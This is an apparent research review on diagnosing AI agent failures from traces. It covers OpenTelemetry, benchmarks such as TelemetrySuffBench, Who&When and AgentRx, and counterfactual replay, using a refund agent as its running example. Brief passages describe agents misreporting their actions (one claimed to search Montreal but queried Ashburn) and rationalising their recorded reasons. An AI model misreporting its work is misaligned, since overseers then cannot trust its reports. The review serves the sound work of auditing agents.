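The trace's parent links don't supply the missing causes either. In the refund run, the parent of the payment span is the span for the whole agent run. No parent link connects the payment to the policy search or to the third model call, which requested the payment. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, a span has at most one parent, but the third model call could have depended on anything in its context.

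OpenTelemetry's *Overview* explains that developers can also link a span to any number of related spans, for example when one operation combines the results of several others. The retailer could link the third model call to the order lookup and the policy search. These links would accurately record where the model's input came from, but the program would add the same ones whether the agent followed the policy, gave in to the plea or misread the date.

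*AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method for finding the root cause of failures in multi-agent systems by building a richer graph from logs. The method links two actions if the same agent took them consecutively, if they are connected by a message between agents, or if one uses data the other produced. It finds the data links by tracking references to variables. In ordinary code this can narrow down the possible causes, because a function usually reads only a few variables. But an agent's loop typically sends the model a single list of messages containing every earlier result, so this tracking would link a model call to nearly everything before it.

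*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agent runs, distinguishes what a step used or produced from what it depended on. Software can read the first from a log. To find out whether one step depended on another, an investigator has to remove or change something and run the agent again. The exception is a step that the surrounding program starts automatically in response to an event, since the program's code guarantees the dependence. The survey also does not count time order as dependence. A log can show that one agent sent another a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it".

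The problem gets worse when an agent delegates work to a subagent. Events inside the subagent may have influenced the parent agent's next decision, but the parent agent can't determine which ones without inspecting the subagent's run. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (April 2026), a formal model of agent traces, gives each event a single parent partly for this reason.

### Success codes and delayed failures

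Every operation in the refund run finished without an error, but this is weaker evidence of a correct refund than it appears. OpenTelemetry reserves the status Ok for operations that a developer or operator has validated as successful. It advises instrumentation libraries to leave the status Unset unless there is an error, so most spans that look successful only have no recorded error. If someone sets Ok, analysis tools should suppress errors they would otherwise raise for that span. A developer who marks every completed payment as Ok would therefore make a wrong refund harder to notice.

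Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that an agent's plan can be wrong even if every service it calls returns HTTP 200, the code for success. The health checks that cloud platforms run on ordinary services can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one with the same code.

Steinder and Franke also describe temporal displacement, in which an error surfaces long after the step that introduced it. In their illustrative example, an agent reads a stale memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18. Suppose the record is a saved note that the refund limit is 60 days. The memory service returns the note successfully, and the next fourteen steps may be reasonable given what it contains. An engineer working backwards from the failure will go through all of them before reaching a read that appears to have succeeded. OpenTelemetry's spans don't record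 how fresh a memory is, according to Steinder and Franke, so the engineer may not recognise the problem even then.

Delay also affects which traces are kept. A tail sampler keeps or drops a trace soon after it ends, so if the accounts department spots the wrong refund a month later, the trace may already be gone because nothing looked wrong at the time. The original mistake may also lie outside the trace, for example in the decision not to delete the old policy when the new one came in.

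### Can software recover the reasons from saved text?

Vispute and Kadam, two engineers at Oracle, argue in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (March 2026) that an agent's reasons are hard to recover even from a very full record. They assume an investigator has the full text of every model response and a saved state that includes the message history, the agent framework's internal values and every tool call with its result. For each step, the investigator needs to recover the agent's intent, what it concluded from the result, how that conclusion changed its strategy, and which version of its plan it was following. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can in general reconstruct these faithfully, in a form comparable across runs, unless the agent records them at the time.

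They give three reasons, all illustrated by an agent that investigates a database failure:

- **Intent multiplicity.** The agent checks the listener, the program that accepts connections to the database. In one run it does so because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in another because it noticed "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls and saved state are identical.
- **Observation ambiguity.** The check shows that two nodes are working and a third has no listener. The saved state contains that result, but the agent's conclusion, that the missing listener explains the customers' connection failures, is an interpretation. Software would have to extract it from the surrounding text and would sometimes get it wrong.
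- **Inference volatility.** The agent decides to abandon its plan and investigate the third node. It may or may not write this down, and the wording varies with the model, the temperature and the prompt.

Only intent multiplicity has the form of the proof above, where two causes produce the same record, and it doesn't quite work under Vispute and Kadam's own assumptions. A typical language model carries nothing from one call to the next except the text in its context. If two runs have the same model and exactly the same text, the network performs the same computation in both, apart from small numerical differences. Any difference in intent must then appear somewhere in the text, or it isn't a difference in what the model computed. The example is much stronger when the provider withholds the reasoning text, because the two intents could then appear in text that nobody saved.

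Observation ambiguity and inference volatility are problems of extraction. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this, and claim only that the recovered reasons won't be stable and easy to query, not that recovering them is logically impossible. That is plausible, but they present no measurements, and their evaluation was still being planned. Another model could read a thousand saved runs and sort the conclusions into uniform fields. Their paper leaves open how that model's errors would compare with those in the agent's own account.

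Vispute and Kadam propose that the agent write its intent, observation and inference into fixed fields as it works, in what they call an Agent Execution Record. This would make it much easier to count how often agents change their plans, for example. But the fields contain the agent's own account of its reasoning, and they warn that it may rationalise its choice or write something plausible but empty. The refund agent could enter "order qualifies under the refund policy" whether it had followed the old policy, yielded to the plea or misread the date, and the records would again be identical.

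Vispute and Kadam propose a partial check, in which separate software intercepts the agent's tool calls and compares them with the agent's account of what it did. This would catch an error they describe from their own deployment, where the agent reported searching the Montreal region but its request named Ashburn. They say the check covers the agent's actions but does not verify its stated reasons.

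### Reproducing a decision and explaining it

A good objection to the non-identifiability argument is that it would not apply to a complete record of the computation. A model is a computer program, and its output follows from its weights, the full context, the sampling settings, the random numbers and the exact order of the arithmetic. A record containing all of these would fix every number in the computation, so two runs that differed in any relevant way would leave different records.

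Recording the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, may not be enough to reproduce a model's output. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, but describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. One reason is that servers process several customers' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of this batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

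Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now include such routines, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) tested a different method by running 32 prompts alone and then in a batch of 32, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6. All three models produced the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities, though the outputs were at most eight tokens long. Steinder and Franke's statement that replaying an agent doesn't reproduce its failures is therefore too strong as a general rule.

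Different decisions can often produce identical telemetry for customers of hosted models, who have neither the weights nor control over the servers. They may not control the sampling either. Google's Gemini models have ignored the temperature setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to a reference in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026).

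Suppose the retailer runs its own model and has kept everything. An engineer replays the third model call and gets `issue_refund` again, token for token, every time. She still doesn't know whether to delete the old policy, rewrite the instructions or change the date format. To explain the decision, she needs to know what would have changed it. In the web shop, she could read that from a line of code. The agent's complete record also determines the answer, but it consists of billions of weights and a long text, so she has to find the answer by experiment or by studying the computation inside the network.

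Exact replay can even mislead her if she changes one thing and keeps the same random numbers. At the point where the agent has a 70 percent chance of issuing the refund, suppose the program issues it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.70. Removing the plea lowers the chance to 60 percent. If the original number was 0.41, the agent still issues the refund and the plea appears irrelevant, but if it was 0.65, the agent declines and the plea appears decisive. The plea changed the probability by the same amount in both cases, so she needs the probabilities themselves, or many repeated runs, to measure its effect.

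## Experiments on diagnosing failures from recorded traces

In a diagnosis experiment, researchers give a language model the record of a failed run and ask it to name the step where the error began. They determine the correct step beforehand so they can measure how often the model finds it. They then hide part of the record and measure again. Some researchers plant the error themselves, so they know the correct step for certain, but the failure is artificial. Others collect runs that failed without a planted error and ask people to decide where each one went wrong.

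### An error that takes effect later

TelemetrySuffBench, which Zhu and Pu published in August 2026, is the most direct test of what telemetry can support. Every run has the same simple job, which is to update one particular record, such as an order, and check the result. To create a failure, a program plants a wrong reference and lets the run continue:

1. The task calls for a change to record A. A registry lists valid references for A and for another record, B.
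2. At one of nine components, such as the planner, the memory or the retrieval step, the program puts in a reference to B. Nothing looks broken, because B's reference is valid too.
3. Several ordinary steps follow.
4. A later component looks up the reference and gets B.
5. A tool updates B without an error.
6. A final check compares the result with the task and reports a mismatch.

The origin step is the one where the program planted the reference. In some runs that reference is out of date, like the second policy in the refund run.

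Zhu and Pu made 108 pairs of failed runs. The runs in each pair have the same task, kind of fault and ending, but the error starts at different components. They added 96 clean runs, for a total of 312 runs. They turned each run into six views that differ only in what the reader can see, and gave them to five models: Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

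| View | What it contains | Detection (F1) | Origin step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content-redacted | Types, statuses and links, with the text blanked out | 78.9–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Metadata | Types, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Generic fields for identity, tools, observations, status and links | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
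| OpenInference-compatible | The same fields | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Structural | Step numbers, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that called every run a failure would score 81.8 percent here, because 216 of the 312 runs failed. The scores near 100 percent are well above that baseline, but the lowest scores in the structural and redacted views are not.

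With full traces, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin of the failure 97.2 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 90.3 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84.7 percent. Qwen 3.7 Max found it only 33.8 percent of the time, so a complete record doesn't help much if the model reading it can't use it. In the metadata view and the two compatible views, no model found the origin in more than one of the 216 failed runs. About 98 percent or more of the answers named the step that updated the wrong record, which is the most conspicuous step still visible.

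Zhu and Pu's OpenTelemetry result is based on a compatible view that leaves out the text that content capture would add. This view is a reasonable stand-in for a trace with default settings, but it understates what the standard can hold.

### Detection without an error message

The near-perfect detection scores also depend on a final check, which the refund run lacks. Someone had already written a test that checked for the right answer, and the trace contained its result.

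Failures are much harder to detect when nothing in the run reports a problem, as Naagarajan and Streif found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). They had small open models act as airline and retail support agents for simulated customers in the τ-bench benchmark, and judged each run by the final state of the database. They then gave the transcripts of 660 runs, 64 of them successful, to a separate model, Mistral-Small-24B, and asked whether each run had failed. The model classified 99 percent of the runs as failures.

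Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether the probability the judge gave to "failed" ranked the runs usefully, even though its verdicts didn't. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judge got 0.433. Using the number of steps in each run as the score gave 0.716, because failed runs tended to be longer.

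This test used one fairly small judge model with one prompt, and a stronger model would probably do better. But Naagarajan and Streif cite other work in which none of five judge models scored above 0.65 on a successor to the same benchmark. A successful support run can end with the same polite message as a failed one, so the text gives the judge little evidence for telling them apart. The refund run also ends with a friendly confirmation.

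### Which parts of the record the models needed

Zhu and Pu next sorted the fields of the full trace into seven groups and removed different combinations of those groups. They did this on 144 of the failed runs and 72 clean ones.

| What the models could read | Origin step found |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except decision content | 0% |
| Everything except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
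| Everything except tool and state detail | 81.2–100% |
| Only identity, decision content, provenance and the verifier's evidence | 86.1–100% |
| The same without identity | 5.6–61.8% |
| Only tool and state detail, the verifier's evidence and final status | 0% |

"Decision content" here means only the reference that a component selected and the kind of link it stands for, which is where the program planted the error. Without it, the records of the two runs in each pair are identical, letter for letter. The formal argument about identical records implies that no consistent method could then score above 50 percent.

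The models scored zero because 98.1 percent of their answers named the step where the reference took effect. The benchmark's design made half of the possible score unattainable, and the models missed the other half by choosing a visible consequence instead of the cause, which was not visible. The result supports Zhu and Pu's claim that a trace has to include the faulty decision, but a benchmark built this way was very unlikely to show anything else.

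A second test used a different kind of planted fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 23 of 25 failed runs with the full trace and in none without the decision content. Removing that content made the runs identical in groups of five, so the highest achievable accuracy was 20 percent.

In this benchmark, provenance means the registry that maps references to records, together with any documents the run retrieved. Removing it leaves the wrong reference visible but hides what it refers to, and the models' accuracy fell by 19.4 to 79.9 percentage points. Some models could evidently compensate by comparing the reference with others in the trace. A trace that lists retrieved documents by ID but omits their text, as OpenTelemetry's conventions allow, is missing the same kind of information.

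Adding identity (which component acted and with which tool) to decision content, provenance and the verifier's evidence also raised accuracy, by 38.2 to 93.8 points. This is encouraging because existing tools already record data such as names and roles well.

More surprisingly, removing the tool inputs, results and state changes didn't hurt four of the five models. Qwen's accuracy rose from 40.3 percent to at least 81.2 percent. Zhu and Pu suggest that detail about later steps can bias a model towards those steps. I don't think this means teams should stop recording tool results, because the faults in this experiment never originate in one, whereas the refund agent may have gone wrong because of a date from the order system. It does suggest that teams should consider which parts of a long trace to show a diagnosing model first.

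These results all come from tasks made by a generator that produces one family of faults in short, regular workflows. When Zhu and Pu froze their method and generated new tasks, full-trace accuracy changed by at most 4.9 points, so the results are stable within that family. But the new tasks came from the same generator, so we can't tell from them whether the same fields would matter for other faults.

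### When the record fits two origins

An investigator who can't tell two explanations apart should say so. Zhu and Pu tested whether a model does this, using 72 pairs of failed runs. They removed fields until both runs in a pair gave the model exactly the same input. The only correct answer was then that the evidence was insufficient, which the instructions allowed. An answer that named a single origin for the failure was unsupported, even if it happened to be right for one of the two runs.

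They made a sparse version of each pair, with few fields left, and a rich one, with as many fields as possible. No model named an origin in any of the sparse cases. The rich cases went very differently:

| Model | Named one origin in rich ambiguous cases | The same, when told to rule out alternatives first | Declined to answer rich cases that had an answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
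| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin in every rich ambiguous case, where the trace was detailed but didn't separate the two possible origins. They did so under all four versions of the instructions that Zhu and Pu tried. Their answers seem to have depended partly on the amount of evidence, since they didn't name a single origin when the trace looked empty but did when it looked detailed.

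Asking a model to eliminate other explanations first helped three of the five, but it also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol refused from about a quarter to a third. On the fresh set of tasks, the instruction also helped DeepSeek, so the table isn't a fixed ranking. The rich cases with an answer also contained different fields from those without one, which may have given some models a hint about which cases were answerable.

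A team that pastes the refund trace into a chatbot and asks for the cause runs the same risk, because a model can write a fluent argument for any of the three explanations.

### Failures that nobody planted

Research on naturally occurring failures largely starts with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*) collected the runs by giving these systems questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

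Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with the mistake at step t corrected. Then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

This claim is about a run that never took place, and the three annotators judged it by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had visited. They needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and each was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed.

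The researchers then tried three ways of having a model find the agent and step responsible for a failure: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. On the Magentic-One runs, no method found the step more than 8.77 percent of the time. Scores have risen since those tests, which used models from early 2025, but the logs were also part of the problem.

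### What missing inputs cost

The Who&When logs contain each agent's output but not its full input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, went through all 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21 percent of them a developer could not reliably find the error from outputs alone. An output log shows the order in which agents spoke, but not their instructions or which earlier messages the program put into each agent's context. If the refund program had shortened the search results and cut out the current policy before the third model call, someone reading only the outputs could blame the model for ignoring a rule it had never received.

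Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, by placing a small program between the agents and their models to record every request and response. It contains 220 failed runs: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. They had a model, GPT-4o by default, diagnose the runs with parts of the record removed. In the results below, the model could look up individual steps during the diagnosis and was given the correct answer to the original task.

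| What the model could read | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description and configuration of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Compared with outputs alone, the full trace improved step accuracy by 76 percent and agent accuracy by 22 percent. The gain was probably larger for steps because an agent's role often identifies it as the one at fault, while finding the faulty message among its twenty requires knowing what the agent had read before each one. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy with the full trace dropped to 26 percent.

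This is probably the best measurement of what a team loses by not recording prompts. It understates that loss for teams that use OpenTelemetry's defaults, because even the condition with the least information included the full text of the outputs. Zhu and Pu ran their five models on 218 of the same runs with all text blanked out, and no model found any of the decisive steps.

With the text in place, those five models found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3 percent of the runs, although four of them had scored between 84 and 98 percent on planted errors. Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of every long request to fit a 3,000-character limit, which may explain part of the drop, but natural failures are clearly much harder to diagnose than planted errors.

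An error's position in the run also affects how easily it can be found. In the Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' method found 52 percent of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 8 percent of those in the first. They suggest that a bad plan looks reasonable until later steps fail, whereas a late mistake tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. An October 2026 paper calls this problem "downstream contamination". In an example from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of the failed recovery attempts, because they look worse than the click.

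### Checking each step against a rule

A program can check a long trace for specific contradictions before a model judges it. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), developed mostly at Microsoft, writes a list of constraints for each failed run, based on the tools' specifications, the company's policy if there is one, and the run itself. For example, if a tool returns a list of T-shirts and the agent tells the customer that 11 are available, AgentRx writes a check that recounts the list. It records every violation with the evidence for it, and a judge model uses this record to identify the critical step and assign the failure to one of nine categories.

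Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs, including retail support conversations, investigations of cloud outages at Microsoft and runs taken from Who&When. It improved step localisation by 75 percent on average over earlier methods, and categorisation by 30 percent over a judge without the added evidence.

The annotators first marked every failure in a run, then chose as the critical failure the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, so finding *an* error in such a run is easy. In three of the four groups of runs, the annotators attributed about a third of the critical failures to an agent misinterpreting a tool's output. A misread date in the refund run would fall into this category.

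Given the retailer's current policy, AgentRx could plausibly write a constraint against refunding orders older than 30 days, calculate the order's age and flag the refund. An engineer would then know that the third model call broke the rule and could prove it with the order's age. She would still have to find out whether the model had relied on the old policy, the plea or the wrong date.

### Scores in late 2026

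Two papers from October 2026 report results on Who&When and TraceElephant. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to read the trace, and trains a small network to recognise origin steps from Qwen's activations. The method doesn't need the failed agent's activations, so it works for agents with closed models. SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, also uses a second model's activations. When a late step looks suspicious, SOAP passes that suspicion back to the earlier steps that the late step seems to draw on.

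The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. All rows except the last are from Jin and colleagues, who left out TraceElephant's SWE-Agent runs. CHIEF has a model build a graph of causes from the log before it chooses a step.

| Method | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
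|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace at once | 27.4 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 29.4 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 25.2 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

The SOAP figures come from a random half of each collection, so small differences between the last two rows are not meaningful. Naagarajan and Streif list a higher score than any of these, 51.6 percent on the generated teams, for a system called RAFFLES, which neither October paper includes in its comparison. The best methods now find the labelled step in a quarter to a half of natural failures. This is a big improvement on 2025, but the results are still too unreliable for a team to act on without checking.

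A shortlist is more useful. On the Captain-Agent runs, ReCast's top five choices included the labelled step 78 percent of the time, so an engineer who would otherwise read about 25 steps could start with those five.

Jin and colleagues also report 84.1 percent on a benchmark called AFTraj-2K and 91.4 percent on Who&When Pro. For these tests they trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark, which is a considerable advantage. The makers of Who&When Pro also planted its errors, injecting a mistake into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. Without any such training, GPT-5.6 Luna got 63.6 percent on it step by step, about twice its best score on natural failures. The runs average about six steps, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. But planted errors also have more reliable labels, because the researchers know what they changed. Low scores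 on natural failures could therefore come from mistakes by the models or mistakes in the labels.

### Which step is the right answer?

The benchmarks define the origin of a failure differently. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step after which the run could no longer succeed. Suppose that, in the refund run, a more precise search would have returned only the current policy and the agent would then have refused the refund. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the error began at the second model call, which wrote the search. By Chen and colleagues' definition, it began at the third, because the agent could still have followed the right policy until it issued the refund. If the retailer had a second agent that checked refunds, Chen and colleagues would put the decisive step at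 that agent's approval. A model that identifies the search as the origin is right on the first benchmark and wrong on the second, though the retailer might want to fix both steps.

One such conflict occurs in a run that appears in both collections. The Who&When label marks an error from which, according to Barke and colleagues, the agents recovered by switching from the web browser to the file reader. Barke and colleagues instead label a later step, where an agent made up a file path.

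People disagree even when they share a definition. Before they discussed their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on a similar measure, from 30 runs. They take it as evidence that their categories are well defined, so it may measure agreement on the type of failure more than on the step. Models do no better. Jin and colleagues had three leading models label the 1,496 failed runs in ReCast's training data. The models that gave a valid answer agreed unanimously on only 766 runs, and people had to settle another 384.

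Many failures may not have a single origin. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81 percent of traces in TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, have more than one marked error. *SIRCA* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of root causes, which an extra stage must reduce to one step before a benchmark like Who&When can score it.

Naagarajan and Streif's airline and retail runs show how much a labelling rule can distort the scores. They used the simulator to look for the first action after which the correct result was out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, had such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. By convention, the label for these runs goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

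As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time on three sets of these runs. It beat every other method tested on them, including GPT-4o as a judge. In one set, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one step, so the rule was bound to be right on those. On failures with a confirmed decisive action, it did little better than chance.

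*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the 67 to 96 percent as a finding about existing benchmarks, but it applies only to the three sets that Naagarajan and Streif generated themselves. On Who&When, the best such rule for Magentic-One is to always pick the last step, which is right 12 percent of the time. For the generated teams, it is to always pick the first step, which is right 16 percent of the time. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published Who&When results and found that six beat these rules by more than chance would explain, but the best results from the original 2025 paper do not.

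Naagarajan and Streif also told a judge model their convention that the point of giving up counts as decisive. On the same traces, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent for one set of runs and from 5 to 31 percent for another. For the first set, at least, most of the model's apparent errors came from interpreting the question differently.

Canale and Soulis avoid labels altogether: they let the model change one action and then run the agent again to see whether it succeeds.

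## Experiments that replay a run with one thing changed

Counterfactual replay restarts a recorded run just before a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent carry on. If refunds mostly stop once the outdated policy is missing, the decision depended on that policy, whichever step an annotator would have labelled as decisive. An agent can act differently each time it runs, so one changed run proves little. The procedure is therefore a small experiment:

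1. Restore what the agent had read, and everything its tools could reach, as they were immediately before the step.
2. Run the agent from there many times with nothing changed, and count the bad outcomes.
3. Change one input or action, and run the agent the same number of times.
4. Compare the two rates.

### Replaying the refund

The retailer's engineer restarts the refund run at the third model call, where the agent chose to pay. She doesn't need the payment tool, because she can stop each replay as soon as the model names its next action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes this cheap form of replay, which keeps the history fixed, edits the context at one decision and compares samples of the next action alone. Suppose she runs 20 replays of each kind, with these invented results:

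| Context | Refund granted | Rate | Fall from the unchanged rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | | |
| Without the outdated policy | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Without the pleading | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions, with n runs of each kind:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

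The square root is about 0.104 in both comparisons, which gives a margin of about 0.20. The formula is only approximate for 20 runs, especially when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

The engineer can conclude that, for this model and this context, the outdated policy greatly raised the chance of a refund, so deleting it is a good fix. She can't conclude that the pleading had no effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of 25 percentage points. To shrink the margin of error to 5 percentage points, she would need more than 330 runs of each kind.

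She can also use the results to judge whether the agent misread the date, which she didn't change. If it usually did, the order would seem to qualify even under the current policy, so refunds should have continued without the old one. They mostly stopped, so the agent probably didn't usually misread the date, though misreading could still explain the remaining 3 in 20.

These rates describe what the model tends to do, but they also set a minimum for the chance that this particular refund depended on the old policy. If the rates are accurate, 90 of every 100 runs end in a refund with the policy, and 15 do without it. At most 15 of those 90 refunds would have happened anyway, so at least 75 depended on the policy. The chance that this refund was one of them is therefore at least 75/90, or 83 percent.

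She could also edit the old policy instead of removing it. If changing its limit from 60 days to 40 stopped the refunds too, the model was probably using the number, not just responding to a second document about refunds.

### Having the agent choose again

The engineer had three possible causes to test, all visible at one step. In a longer run, she may not know which step to examine. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) describes software that tests every step in turn. It treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of rules that each produce one quantity from earlier ones plus chance. At step k, the language model sees a state sₖ, its full context, and draws an action aₖ with probability π(aₖ | sₖ). A tool then returns a result oₖ. When the run ends, a function Y scores the outcome.

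An investigator can intervene in five ways: have the model choose again at step k, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. The search is based on the first, which Shah calls resampling. The tool keeps the recorded actions before step k, has the same model choose again at step k, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how much the rate of bad outcomes falls.

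Letting the run continue after a resampled step creates a confound, because the later steps are resampled too. Suppose a three-step run failed only because of step 2, which goes wrong half the time. Resampling step 2 cuts the failure rate from 100 to 50 percent, but so does resampling step 1, because step 2 then runs again. Resampling step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference, here step 2, and calls it the point of commitment. This is close to Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive step. The point of commitment can come later than the original mistake if some later step had a good chance of correcting it.

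Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when resampled. If B stays as recorded, resampling A cuts the failure rate by 0.70, and the same holds for B. These effects add up to 1.40, although resampling both steps cuts the rate by only 0.91, from 1 to 0.09. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this double counting. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S stay as recorded and the others run afresh. A's share is its average contribution over the two orders in which the steps can join S:

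φ(A) = ½ [ v({A}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({A,B}) − v({B}) ] = ½ (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

B gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. In Shah's test of such a failure, the tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and roughly zero for a third step that had no influence.

This shows the arithmetic works on artificial systems where Shah built in the causes. He reports no test against known causes in a real agent, and his demonstrations use simulated tools.

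Resampling would also do badly on the refund run. The unchanged agent grants the refund in 18 of 20 replays, so resampling the third call lowers the rate only from 1 to 0.90, which 20 replays can't reliably distinguish from no effect. The cause is misleading text that the agent read, and resampling from the same text will usually produce the same decision. The engineer would have to use one of Shah's other interventions and remove the policy, so she must already suspect it.

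### Repairs as evidence of a cause

Other researchers replace an action with a better one and check whether the run then succeeds. An early example is AgenTracer (2025), which, according to Shah, substitutes a correct action during a replay and uses the results to train a model that scores steps.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) turns the idea into a score for each step. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to step i, and the method works out what would follow from each. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise. Among the corrections that work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

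The method found a successful repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. The rate was 52.4 percent on school mathematics, 44.5 percent on medical web research, 41.2 percent on programming and 21.9 percent on hard search questions.

These numbers are weaker evidence about causes than they look. For the two kinds of web task, Bonagiri and colleagues had a model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded, instead of running the agent again. Their accounts conflict on whether they reran it for the mathematics tasks. They checked 30 claimed repairs by hand for each web benchmark and found that 9 to 14 percent were wrong. The prompts that asked for repairs also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without that answer, the repair rate on the hard search questions fell by 21 percentage points, about as much as the whole reported rate.

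CausalFlow also has no equivalent of the 20 unchanged replays, so a pointless correction can look effective when the agent would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The method gives each step three chances for this to happen. A repair can also succeed without addressing the cause of the failure. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer without identifying a faulty step, repaired 80.3 percent of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow.

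### Explaining a failure and preventing one

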